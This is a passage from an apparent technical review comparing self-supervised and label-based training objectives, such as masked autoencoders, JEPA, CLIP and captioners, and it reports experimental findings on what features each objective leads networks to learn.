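The filtering experiment shows where the information about labels lies, but not what a trained autoencoder keeps. Balestriero and LeCun also followed several deep autoencoders through training and found that the networks learned the high-variance directions first and the others exponentially more slowly. This is why a reconstruction can look convincing long before the code is useful for recognition.

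They also trained pairs of autoencoders on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One network in each pair learned only to reconstruct images, while the other also had a classifier attached to its code during training. The two reached the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, but classification accuracy at a given error ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A large enough code has room for the useful features, but including them barely changes the reconstruction loss because they account for so little of the error.

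### Masked autoencoders

Hiding part of the picture changes which features reduce the error. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, made this approach work at scale for images, in five steps:

1. Cut the picture into a grid of 196 square patches and remove 75% of them at random.
2. Pass the 49 visible patches through an encoder, which turns each into a list of numbers.
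3. Insert a placeholder at every empty position. All placeholders are the same learned vector, with position information added.
4. Pass the full grid through a smaller network, the decoder, which outputs pixel values.
5. Compute the squared error on the hidden patches only, and adjust both networks to reduce it.

After training, the decoder goes and the encoder processes whole pictures.

He and colleagues deliberately hide a high share of patches because, they argue, a network can fill in a single missing patch by continuing the colours and lines around it, with little understanding of objects. When they raised the share of hidden patches to 75%, the accuracy of a linear probe for ImageNet labels rose from 54.6% to 73.5%. Masked language models typically hide only 15% of a text, because words are harder to guess from their neighbours.

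Masking discourages a network from storing local detail, but not from storing a background that runs through the whole picture. In the variance example, suppose the visible part of a picture contains a fine texture with variance 9 that has nothing to do with the hidden part, and a trace of the object with variance 1 that continues into the hidden part. To reproduce the visible part, a one-number code should store the texture. To predict the hidden part, the texture is useless, while storing the object removes one unit of error, so the same squared-error loss now favors the object. But a meadow that continues under the mask is also predictable, and if its variance is 9, the code stores the meadow instead of the object.

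Balestriero and LeCun reach a compatible result for linear autoencoders. Masking often brought reconstruction closer to classification, but the best mask size varied between datasets, and on a set of handwritten Arabic digits almost every kind of masking moved the two further apart. They also prove that adding independent noise of equal strength to every pixel does not affect a later classifier, because the noise affects every direction equally and so leaves the order of the directions unchanged.

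Predicting pixels also affects what the network's layers learn to do. He and colleagues found that probe accuracy rose from 65.5% with a one-layer decoder to 73.5% with an eight-layer one. They attribute this to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in producing pixels. If the decoder is too shallow, the last layers of the encoder have to do some of this work, and the probe uses the output of those layers. When they retrained the whole encoder on labels, the depth of the decoder hardly mattered (84.8% with one layer, 84.9% with eight), so the shallow decoder had made the useful features harder for the probe to use without removing them.

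### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, keeps the hidden regions but replaces the pixel target with a learned summary. It is a case of the latent prediction loss introduced earlier. Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, built the image version, I-JEPA. Training proceeds as follows:

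1. Choose four rectangular target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the picture.
2. Choose a large context block, covering at least 85% of the picture, and cut out whatever overlaps with the targets.
3. Pass what remains of the context through the context encoder.
4. Pass the *whole* picture through a second network, the target encoder, and take the part of its output that corresponds to each target block.
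5. Give a predictor the encoded context and the position of a target block, and have it predict the target encoder's output there.
6. Use the squared error between prediction and target to adjust the predictor and the context encoder.

The target encoder sees the whole picture, so its summary of a patch on the cow's flank can reflect that the patch belongs to a cow. It can also leave out the exact arrangement of hairs, which no one could predict from the rest of the picture.

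This freedom also makes *collapse* possible, the zero-loss solution mentioned earlier in which both encoders output a constant. A masked autoencoder cannot collapse this way because its targets are pixels, which training cannot change. I-JEPA's target encoder is a moving average of the context encoder's weights, so its targets change gradually. The constant solution still exists, but Assran and colleagues report that in practice the averaging was essential to avoid it.

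Other designs penalise collapse directly. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, use a JEPA with two additional loss terms. One penalises any output coordinate that varies too little across examples, and the other penalises coordinates that duplicate one another. They also test LeJEPA, which has no second encoder. It compares two altered versions of the same input and requires the outputs, projected onto random directions, to follow a normal distribution, which constant outputs cannot do. Despite this penalty, LeJEPA often collapsed in their tests until they changed how they altered the inputs. Contrastive losses, discussed earlier, prevent collapse by pushing the outputs for different inputs apart.

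To isolate the effect of the target, Assran and colleagues trained a version of I-JEPA that predicted pixels. A linear classifier fitted to the frozen features with 1% of the ImageNet labels reached 66.9% accuracy with latent targets and 40.7% with pixels, although the pixel version had trained for 800 epochs and the latent one for 500. The choice of hidden region mattered just as much, so moving the loss into a latent space is not enough by itself to give high accuracy. In a smaller network, the four-block scheme gave 54.2%, while hiding scattered patches, one large block or three quarters of the picture gave between 15.5% and 20.2%.

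Assran and colleagues also trained a separate generator to turn I-JEPA's predictions back into pictures. The pictures shared parts such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, in the correct pose, but differed in fine detail and background. This suggests that the predictions contained information about the object but little about the scenery. However, the examples were selected, and they reflect the predictor's averaged output, not everything in the encoder.

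### Size against stability

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) work out when a latent loss should do better than a reconstruction loss. They analyse linear networks that train on *augmented* pictures, which are copies with random alterations such as noise or a change of colour. In the reconstruction version, the network must produce the original picture from an altered copy. In the joint-embedding version, it must give two altered copies of a picture similar outputs. To prevent collapse, each dimension of the output must have unit variance across the data and be uncorrelated with the other dimensions.

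For independent features, their solutions reduce to a score for each feature. Let $v$ be the feature's variance across pictures and $a$ the variance that the alterations add to it. A network with limited storage keeps the features with the highest scores:

$$\text{reconstruction: }\frac{v^2}{v+a},\qquad \text{joint embedding: }\frac{v}{v+a}.$$

The joint-embedding score is the share of a feature's variation that survives the alterations. The reconstruction score multiplies this share by the feature's size.

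In the earlier example, the background has $v=9$ and the object has $v=1$. If the alterations add 0.1 to the object's variance, the object scores 0.91 under both losses. For the background to score lower, the alterations must add more than 0.9 to its variance under joint embedding, but more than 80 under reconstruction. If they leave the background unchanged, it scores 1 under joint embedding and outscores the object there too. Joint embedding is much easier to steer away from the background, but someone still has to choose alterations that disturb the background more than the object.

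The advantage reverses when the irrelevant features are small, which in this two-feature case means that the background has lower variance than the object. Reconstruction then already favors the object and depends less on the alterations. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction where irrelevant variation is weak and nobody knows which alterations would be suitable.

They also prove that, with enough examples, a linear network trained on labels can learn to ignore the irrelevant features whatever the alterations, while neither of the label-free methods can. This does not show that labels prevent shortcuts, because the irrelevant features in their model are random noise unrelated to the label, whereas a shortcut such as the grass behind a cow is correlated with the label.

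Experiments with deep networks agree with the direction the theory predicts. Van Assel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen features from three methods, using ImageNet images corrupted by pixelation, noise or blur. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding methods. DINO and BYOL also train on hand-designed image alterations that masked autoencoders don't use, so the methods differ in more than whether the loss compares pixels or embeddings. The theory also doesn't cover I-JEPA directly, because the theory's linear model matches two views and has no predictor.

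Which details are irrelevant also depends on the later task. The largest masked autoencoder in Assran and colleagues' comparison was more accurate than I-JEPA at counting objects in a picture (90.5% against 86.7%), although I-JEPA was better at naming them. Major and colleagues found a larger difference between tasks on time series. They trained LeJEPA to ignore rapid fluctuations, and on handwriting recognition its frozen features gave more than three times the accuracy of an untrained network. On forecasting, the features raised the error by up to 101%. A forecast needs exact values, which a loss that rewards stable features does not train a network to keep.

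### Intuitive physics from video

Researchers can use video to test whether prediction leads to concepts that no one labelled. Developmental psychologists show infants a possible and an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and take a longer look as a sign of surprise. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to V-JEPA, a video version of the architecture. During training, V-JEPA predicts the target encoder's summary of hidden regions of a clip. For the test, Garrido and colleagues gave it the first frames of a video, had it predict the summary of the following frames, and measured the error against the actual summary. The network passes on a pair of videos if the impossible one gives the larger error, so guessing scores 50%.

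V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, which predicts hidden pixels, did only marginally better than networks with random weights. However, the two models had different training data, and Garrido and colleagues say the result doesn't rule out that pixel prediction can produce an understanding of physics. The test also measures surprise as each model's prediction error in its own target space, which is pixels for VideoMAEv2. VideoMAEv2 could encode that a ball still exists behind a screen without this having much effect on its average pixel error.

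Varying V-JEPA's own training gives cleaner evidence. A version trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still scored over 70% on every property tested in IntPhys. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered IntPhys scores by only about 5 points, though in earlier work it had lowered video classification scores by about 20. The content of the training videos mattered more. Tutorials gave the best results, while short clips of hand movements gave scores close to chance.

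The understanding was also uneven. A medium-sized V-JEPA did much better than untrained networks on tests of whether objects continue to exist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. It did not do significantly better on tests of whether objects keep their colour, pass through one another or move when struck. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions are rare in the training videos and that the frame rate is too low to capture precise contact. On filmed scenes, V-JEPA also failed at gravity and solidity, but those tests depend on an earlier clip that the network never receives. LeCun, who proposed the JEPA family in 2022, is a coauthor of both this study and the critique of reconstruction, so replications by other groups would be especially valuable.

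### Predicting text and tracking its source

A language model predicts tokens, not latent summaries, so it has no way to drop an unpredictable detail from its target. It can still gain from representing something that the text never states. Suppose a farm diary contains only the words "hay" and "grass", and describes a cow that is either in the barn or in the meadow. In the barn, each word is "hay" with probability 0.8; in the meadow, with probability 0.2. Write $s$ for the unstated location. The best prediction is

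$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_s p(x_{t+1}\mid s)\,p(s\mid x_{\le t}).$$

The last factor is the reader's *belief state*, the probability of each location given the words so far. The probability of the barn starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.8 after "hay" and 0.94 after a second "hay". At that point, the probability of another "hay" is 0.76. If a model ignores the location and always gives "hay" a probability of 0.5, its loss on the next word is on average 0.21 bits higher than that of a model that tracks the location. The loss therefore favors computing something equivalent to the belief state, even though no training example mentions a barn.

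Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Emergent World Representations* using Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over any opposing discs they enclose. They trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of squares, with no board and no rules. The trained model's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised openings can't explain this, because a model trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves still made almost no errors on games with that opening.

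They then fitted probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% in an untrained model, while linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when the labels distinguished the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent, instead of black from white. With these labels, the same rule for legal moves applies on every turn.

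To test whether the model also uses the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then ran the remaining layers. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. By this measure, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, so the model could not have been recalling a similar game. Nanda and colleagues got comparable results by adding or subtracting a single direction per square.

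In Othello, the moves so far determine the board, whereas most text leaves its source uncertain. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small models on sequences from random processes with known hidden states. When a process has three hidden states, a belief assigns a probability to each and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one such process, an ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the trained model's activations to the triangle reproduced that fractal, which emerged during training.

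They also considered a process in which two different beliefs can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. For example, suppose two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The model's activations distinguished such beliefs, although the researchers had to combine several layers to see this. Training a model to predict one token at a time can therefore reward it for keeping information that becomes useful later. These results don't show whether the model uses the information it encodes.

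### Accurate predictions without the law

The hidden state behind a sequence need not include everything a scientist would call its cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to continue them very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, which follows from Newton's law of gravitation, but its outputs were poor. When they searched for a simple formula that matched those outputs, they got a physically meaningless one, and it differed for each sample of solar systems.

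An orbit can be predictable without any reference to force. For a planet on a circular orbit around the origin that moves through an angle $\omega$ per time step, positions satisfy

$$x_{t+1}=2\cos(\omega)\,x_t-x_{t-1}.$$

A model can estimate $\omega$ from earlier positions and continue the orbit exactly. The rule contains no masses and would not help find the force between two new bodies. Elliptical orbits need a more complicated rule, but a model can also extend them from their geometry without computing a force.

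Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They fine-tuned models on small datasets for new tasks and examined which positions the models treated alike. The models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, even if the discs differed. This is compatible with the interventions, which changed individual squares and measured the effect on legal moves. A model can represent the board well enough to predict legal moves and still use a coarser summary when it generalises to other tasks. Poor results after fine-tuning also don't prove that the information is absent, since a few examples may not be enough for the model to learn to use it.

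### When teacher forcing removes the lesson

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a task where, unlike in the orbit case, minimizing the loss requires learning the right computation, but training fails to find it. The input describes a graph with several arms that meet at a central node. It lists the connections in random order and names the node at the end of one arm. The model must write out the path from the centre to that node.

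Language models normally train with *teacher forcing*: at each position, the input contains the correct preceding tokens, not the model's own guesses. Once the correct path has left the centre, each node has only one possible successor. The model can find it by looking up the previous node in the list of connections, without using the destination, so the loss on these later steps soon falls close to zero. Only the first step still requires the model to know which arm leads to the destination, and it must now learn this from a single token, without the training signal that the later steps could have given. With five arms, a model that never learns to identify the correct arm picks it 20% of the time.

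In their experiments, models failed in this way on graphs of the same size as those in training. The effect resembles gradient starvation, because learning an easy rule early removes the gradient that would have taught a harder one. Two changes to training support this diagnosis. When the models had to write the path backwards, from the destination to the centre, they learned the task, because each step then has only one possible answer. Hiding the correct preceding tokens during training, which disabled the lookup trick, also let some models solve it. The graphs are artificial, and ordinary text rarely concentrates all the difficulty in one token, so the experiments show that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

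### When prediction requires the concept

Let $u$ stand for the surface cues that a model already uses, such as neighbouring colours or the preceding few words, and $s$ for a concept. For a target $x$, knowing $s$ as well can lower the average log loss by at most

$$I(x;s\mid u)=H(x\mid u)-H(x\mid u,s),$$

the information that the concept adds to the cues. Where this quantity is zero, surface regularities suffice, and the best possible predictor need not represent the concept at all. The force on a planet adds nothing to a sufficiently long record of its positions. The Othello board adds a great deal to the last few moves, and no simple cue in the move list replaces it.

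A positive value means that a perfect predictor must capture whatever part of the concept affects the target, but it guarantees little about what a real network learns. The reduction in loss may be tiny. If a situation like the diary's arises at one token in a thousand, tracking the cow's location lowers the average loss by about 0.0002 bits per token, and a model of limited size can lower its loss more by learning other things. With squared error, the reduction also depends on scale, so a network may capture a large meadow and miss a small animal. The path task also shows that gradient descent can fail to find a large, achievable reduction.

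What the mask hides also affects how useful a feature is for prediction. If the mask covers a few square centimetres of a cow's flank, the surrounding coat determines most of what is missing, and the concept "cow" adds almost nothing. If it covers the whole head, the network has to infer from the body that a muzzle and perhaps horns belong there. But if nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand in meadows, the grass is also good evidence for the missing head. A prediction loss can then lead the network to encode the cow, the meadow and the link between them, and a classifier trained on those features can still base the label on the meadow.

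## Comparing objectives on the same data

A prediction-trained model usually differs from a label-trained one in more than its loss. Its training data often includes more pictures from more varied sources, the model may be larger, and its developers may have cropped, recoloured or blurred the pictures differently during training. If the prediction-trained model recognises a cow on a beach and the label-trained one does not, the reason may be that its training set contained cows on beaches.

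Write $A(o,d)$ for the accuracy under shift of a model trained with objective $o$ on data $d$. A comparison between a prediction-trained model from the web and a label-trained model from ImageNet adds up two differences:

$$\begin{aligned}A(\text{pred},\text{web})-A(\text{label},\text{ImageNet})={}&\big[A(\text{pred},\text{web})-A(\text{pred},\text{ImageNet})\big]\\&+\big[A(\text{pred},\text{ImageNet})-A(\text{label},\text{ImageNet})\big].\end{aligned}$$

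The upper bracket shows the effect of the data, and the lower bracket shows the effect of the objective. Measuring the effect of the objective requires a prediction-trained model that was trained only on ImageNet, and public collections of models often lack the needed combination of objective and dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models. Only the models trained on images with text had used the largest datasets, and none of these image-text models had been trained on ImageNet.

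### CLIP's robustness and its data

CLIP shows how an unmatched comparison can mislead. It has one encoder for pictures and another for captions, and its contrastive loss raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet-trained models lose 12 percentage points of accuracy, while the original CLIP models lost 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of this difference: the number of training pictures (400 million), where the pictures came from, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

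To separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. This gave each photograph a caption as well as a class label, and 94% of the captions contained the name of the class. They trained a CLIP model on the captions and a classifier with the same image encoder on the labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift, so the captions added no effective robustness.

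The caption-trained model was less accurate than the label-trained one, reaching 31.5% on ImageNet compared with 48.7%. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a template such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name, CLIP training reached 50.5%. Text that clearly named the class made the model more accurate, but not more robust than other models of the same accuracy.

They also ran the test in the other direction, on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They took an encoder trained by SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses only pictures, and fine-tuned it on class labels found by searching the captions for class names. They could label only 11.4% of the pictures this way. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted sets, compared with 37.9%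 and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although it had no language model.

The other possible causes explained little. Earlier work had found that discarding random training images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Changing the prompts raised effective robustness only when it also made the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses would have the same effect. Models trained with several contrastive methods on ImageNet images alone had little or no effective robustness.

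The caption experiment used about a thousandth as many pictures as the original CLIP, and its models were weak, so it could have missed a benefit that appears only at larger scale. It also tested only one use of language, since CLIP matches captions to pictures and does not predict their words. An objective can also matter a great deal by making more data usable. Nobody had to sort CLIP's 400 million pictures into classes, because the loss works with captions as people wrote them. That advantage is relevant to a developer choosing a training method, but it is separate from the effect of the loss itself on a network's features.

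### Texture, shape and altered pictures

Models with the same accuracy under shift can still use different features. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured one such difference with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. People tend to answer "knife", and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to answer "elephant". The measure counts only answers that match one of the two:

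$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}.$$

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures with different objectives. One network was trained to identify which of four rotations had been applied to a picture. "Exemplar" training taught a network to give altered copies of the same picture similar representations, as SimCLR does, but with a different loss and different alterations. BigBiGAN trained a picture generator along with an encoder that maps pictures to the generator's input codes. They then froze each network's convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top, using ImageNet labels.

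| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Texture answers | Shape answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | 41.8% | 44.7% | 7.5% | 14.4% |
| Labels | 75.8% | 48.2% | 13.5% | 21.9% |
| BigBiGAN | 55.4% | 37.7% | 17.7% | 31.9% |
| Rotation | 44.4% | 29.8% | 14.2% | 32.3% |
| SimCLR | 69.2% | 29.4% | 17.3% | 37.0% |
| Labels, with SimCLR's alterations | 76.3% | 34.0% | 23.1% | 40.4% |

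SimCLR's 15-point lead in shape bias over a label-trained network is misleading because SimCLR also crops, recolours and blurs its training pictures. A label-trained network given the same treatment had a shape bias 3.4 points higher than SimCLR's. The rotation network's score is also misleading. Its shape bias was higher than the label-trained network's because it gave the correct texture much less often, while it gave the correct shape hardly more often.

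Changing the training images had a far larger effect than changing the objective. In a separate series of label-trained networks, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith added colour distortion, blur and noise to the images, cropped them less aggressively and trained for longer. Shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, but accuracy on sketches of the same classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Standard cropping can keep as little as 8% of a photograph, which may show plenty of a cow's coat but none of its outline, so the outline becomes a less reliable guide to the label during training, whatever the objective.

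The networks that classified by texture still encoded the shape. A linear classifier using the last convolutional layer of a label-trained AlexNet could identify the shape in 77.9% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 65.6%. Every network in the comparison of objectives had a final classifier trained with a label loss, so the scores reflect which features that loss selected from each encoder. They do not apply to a classifier built directly from an image generator, which has no final layer trained on labels.

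### Mistakes on the same pictures

Two models can favour texture equally and still fail on different pictures. *Error consistency* measures how far their mistakes coincide:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of pictures by chance. If the observed share is 84%, then $\kappa=0.5$.

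*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 label-trained networks with eight *self-supervised* ones, which learned their features without human labels, and with more than 130,000 human responses to the same pictures. On edge drawings, silhouettes, and pictures whose shapes and textures conflicted, a label-trained network and a self-supervised one shared as many mistakes as two networks from the same group. Both groups had much less in common with people, whose mean error consistency with one another was 0.32.

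The networks also made similar errors when the researchers added noise to the images. As the noise grew stronger, a label-trained ResNet-50 increasingly classified every image as "knife", and three self-supervised networks increasingly chose "clock". People spread their errors roughly evenly across the categories. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues conclude that label training does not cause the networks' bias toward one category. That is convincing for the encoders, but the self-supervised networks also had a final classifier trained on labels, which could have contributed.

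SimCLR was an exception, with much better accuracy than the other networks on pictures with uniform noise, low contrast or no coarse detail. The study could not separate the effect of the objective from that of the altered training pictures. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's matched network separates the two for texture bias but not for noise. All eight self-supervised networks were contrastive, meaning they were trained to tell pictures apart. Removing labels changed the mistakes of these networks very little, but the study did not test networks that reconstruct or predict hidden parts of a picture.

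### Similarity between representations

Shared mistakes do not require similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues looked at representations directly, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two models place the same pictures in similar positions relative to one another. Two models may agree about photographs of animals but not about tissue slides. For each of 23 datasets, the researchers therefore computed the similarity of every pair of models and collected the results in a list. For two datasets $A$ and $B$, the consistency is the correlation between the two lists,

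$$\rho(s_A,s_B).$$

A high value means that the pairs that are most alike on one dataset are also most alike on the other.

The mean correlation across all pairs of datasets was 0.756. It was highest for pairs of self-supervised models and lowest for pairs of one label-trained model and one image-text model. Architecture and model size made less difference. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a network's features to the categories in its training data, so the features behave less predictably on pictures outside those categories.

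The evidence for this explanation is weak, because objective and training data overlap so much in the collection of models. The self-supervised training tasks were also more varied than the others. Variety alone can raise a correlation, because when some pairs of models are very similar and others very different, their ranking by similarity is easy to preserve. When all pairs are about equally similar, mostly noise is left to correlate. The image-text models were the most similar to one another. High consistency also does not mean that self-supervised models agree with each other or are accurate under shift.

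The relation between similarity and accuracy also depended on the dataset. On datasets with a single kind of subject, pairs of models with similar representations had similar accuracy, and no two accurate models had very different representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had very different representations. Ciernik and colleagues think varied scenes offer more contextual cues, such as a grassy background, so models can succeed in different ways.

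In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) used 260 models to test whether the geometry of a network's representations predicts the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on them. One measure, Self-Cluster, is 0 if the representations spread evenly over a sphere and 1 if they all coincide. Among self-supervised models, lower values went with higher accuracy on five of six datasets, with rank correlations between −0.63 and −0.91. Among label-trained models, the measure had no significant relation to accuracy on any dataset. Tightly bunched representations therefore suggest lower accuracy only in self-supervised models. In label-trained models, bringing the members of a class together helps to reduce the loss.

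This study did not match the models either, and only 32 of them were purely self-supervised. Its results do show that pooling unmatched models can hide stronger correlations within architecture families. Another measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions the representations occupy. Its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 0.24 across all the models, but between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of four architecture families.

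### Writing captions and matching them

A more direct test is to train both models from scratch on the same data. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, did this with a billion pictures and their web captions. For a picture $x$ and a caption with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{caption}}=-\sum_{j}\log p(t_j\mid t_{<j},x),\qquad L_{\text{match}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(x,t)/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{s(x,t')/\tau}}.$$

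In the matching loss, $s$ is the similarity between the representations of a picture and a caption, $\tau$ sets the scale, and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. CLIP adds the same loss with pictures and captions swapped. In both objectives, the caption is like a long, detailed label, which the captioning model has to write and the matching model has to pick out. Neither model has to predict the picture itself.

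Suppose the caption is "a brown cow beside a white horse". To pick it out of thousands of others, a network may need only the words "cow" and "horse". Unless the batch also contains "a white cow beside a brown horse", the matching loss does little to make the network represent which animal is brown. A captioner has to predict "brown" before "cow", so it needs that information from the picture.

The results fit this reasoning. Tschannen and colleagues report that their captioners beat the previous best scores on ARO and SugarCrepe, which test whether a model can distinguish a correct caption from one with altered attributes, relations or word order. But a captioner can also reject "the grass eats the cow" as an unlikely sentence without using the picture, so its higher score may not come entirely from better visual features.

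The vision encoders allow a cleaner comparison. In the smaller pair of models, the captioner had 192 million parameters and the matching model 197 million, and training took 454 and 444 chip-hours per billion examples, respectively. Tschannen and colleagues trained the better captioner to predict all the words of a caption at once for three quarters of the examples. They then froze the encoders and fitted linear classifiers with ten labelled pictures per class.

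This captioner and the matching model were almost equal on ImageNet, at 59.1% and 59.7%. The captioner was better at recognising pet breeds (86.5% against 80.6%) and car models (86.6% against 82.9%), but worse on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 (62.4% against 66.3%). With a newly trained text decoder on top of each frozen encoder, the captioner also answered more questions that required reading text in a picture (62.2% against 56.5%).

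How the captioner predicted words also affected its results. A captioner that always predicted one word at a time reached 57.2% on ImageNet and 58.6% on CIFAR-100. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that later words are often easy to guess from earlier ones, so the encoder learns less about the picture from them. Similarly, in the path-finding task, the correct preceding tokens made the later steps too easy. A captioner that predicts all the words together can't use earlier words as clues. This change added 1.9 points on ImageNet, more than the gap between the better captioner and the matching model.

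The original CLIP model used the same kind of matching loss as Tschannen and colleagues' retrained version, but different data and settings. Its accuracy at identifying car models was 70.2%, compared with 82.9% for the retrained version. That 12.7-point gap is more than three times the 3.7-point gap between captioning and matching, which gives a sense of how much data and other training choices can matter.

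### Two prediction losses on brain scans

Which objective works better can depend on the conditions. On brain scans, two prediction losses ranked in the opposite order from the one Assran and colleagues had found on ordinary photographs.

Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026), in *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, trained a masked autoencoder and a JEPA on 58,781 scans from 8,769 people. They used the same type of encoder for both, trained each for 300 epochs and hid 75% of each scan, but the input sizes and learning rates differed. They then trained the models to detect Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or autism, or to grade tumours. They scored the models by AUC, which for a two-class task is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

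The masked autoencoder did better in all seven combinations of dataset and task. It led by 0.011 to 0.115 when the researchers fine-tuned the encoders, and by 0.041 to 0.234 when they froze them. One possible reason is that some diagnoses depend on fine anatomical detail, which a latent target, unlike a reconstruction target, can leave out. Adding a loss term that emphasised such detail improved the fine-tuned autoencoder in six of the seven settings.

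Another possible reason is the masking, which was the same for both models. Ergün and colleagues hid small cubes scattered through the scan. In the photograph experiments, JEPA did well when it had to predict large blocks and very poorly when it had to predict scattered patches. The shared masking may therefore have suited the autoencoder better. Tuning each objective separately, with the same effort, would be a fairer test, though the settings would no longer match exactly.

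The scans also show that such differences can be unstable. On one Alzheimer's dataset, the extra loss term raised the autoencoder's mean AUC over five splits of the data from 0.866 to 0.945. But the ordinary autoencoder scored only 0.616 on one split. Over the other four, the means were 0.929 without the term and 0.945 with it, so most of the apparent gain came from a single failed run. Most of the other datasets had only one split, so a failure like this would be hard to spot in them.

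### Size of the differences

Accuracy differences in the table are in percentage points.

| Study | Held equal | Compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, ImageNet photographs | Pictures and image encoder | Matching captions against labels | No gain in effective robustness; ImageNet accuracy 17.2 lower with full captions |
| Fang and colleagues, YFCC-15M | Picture collection and architecture | CLIP against SimCLR followed by labels | Similar effective robustness; CLIP 1.1 higher on shifted sets |
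| Hermann, Chen and Kornblith | Pictures, architecture and alterations | SimCLR against labels | Shape bias 3.4 lower with SimCLR |
| Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues | Test pictures; not architecture or alterations | Contrastive training against labels | Mistakes overlap as much between groups as within them |
| Ciernik and colleagues | Test pictures; training data overlap with objective | Self-supervised, image-text and label-trained models | Similarities most consistent among self-supervised models; effect of objective not isolated |
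| Arputharaj and colleagues | Test pictures; models unmatched | Self-supervised against label-trained models | Self-Cluster predicts accuracy only for self-supervised models; effect of objective not isolated |
| Tschannen and colleagues | Image-caption pairs, compute and approximate size | Writing captions against matching them | Captioner 0.6 lower on ImageNet, 3.9 lower on CIFAR-100, 3.7 higher on cars, 5.9 higher on pets |
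| Ergün and colleagues | Scans, encoder type and masking; not input size or learning rate | Masked autoencoder against JEPA, both fine-tuned | AUC 0.011 to 0.115 higher with the autoencoder |

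## Training first on prediction, then on labels

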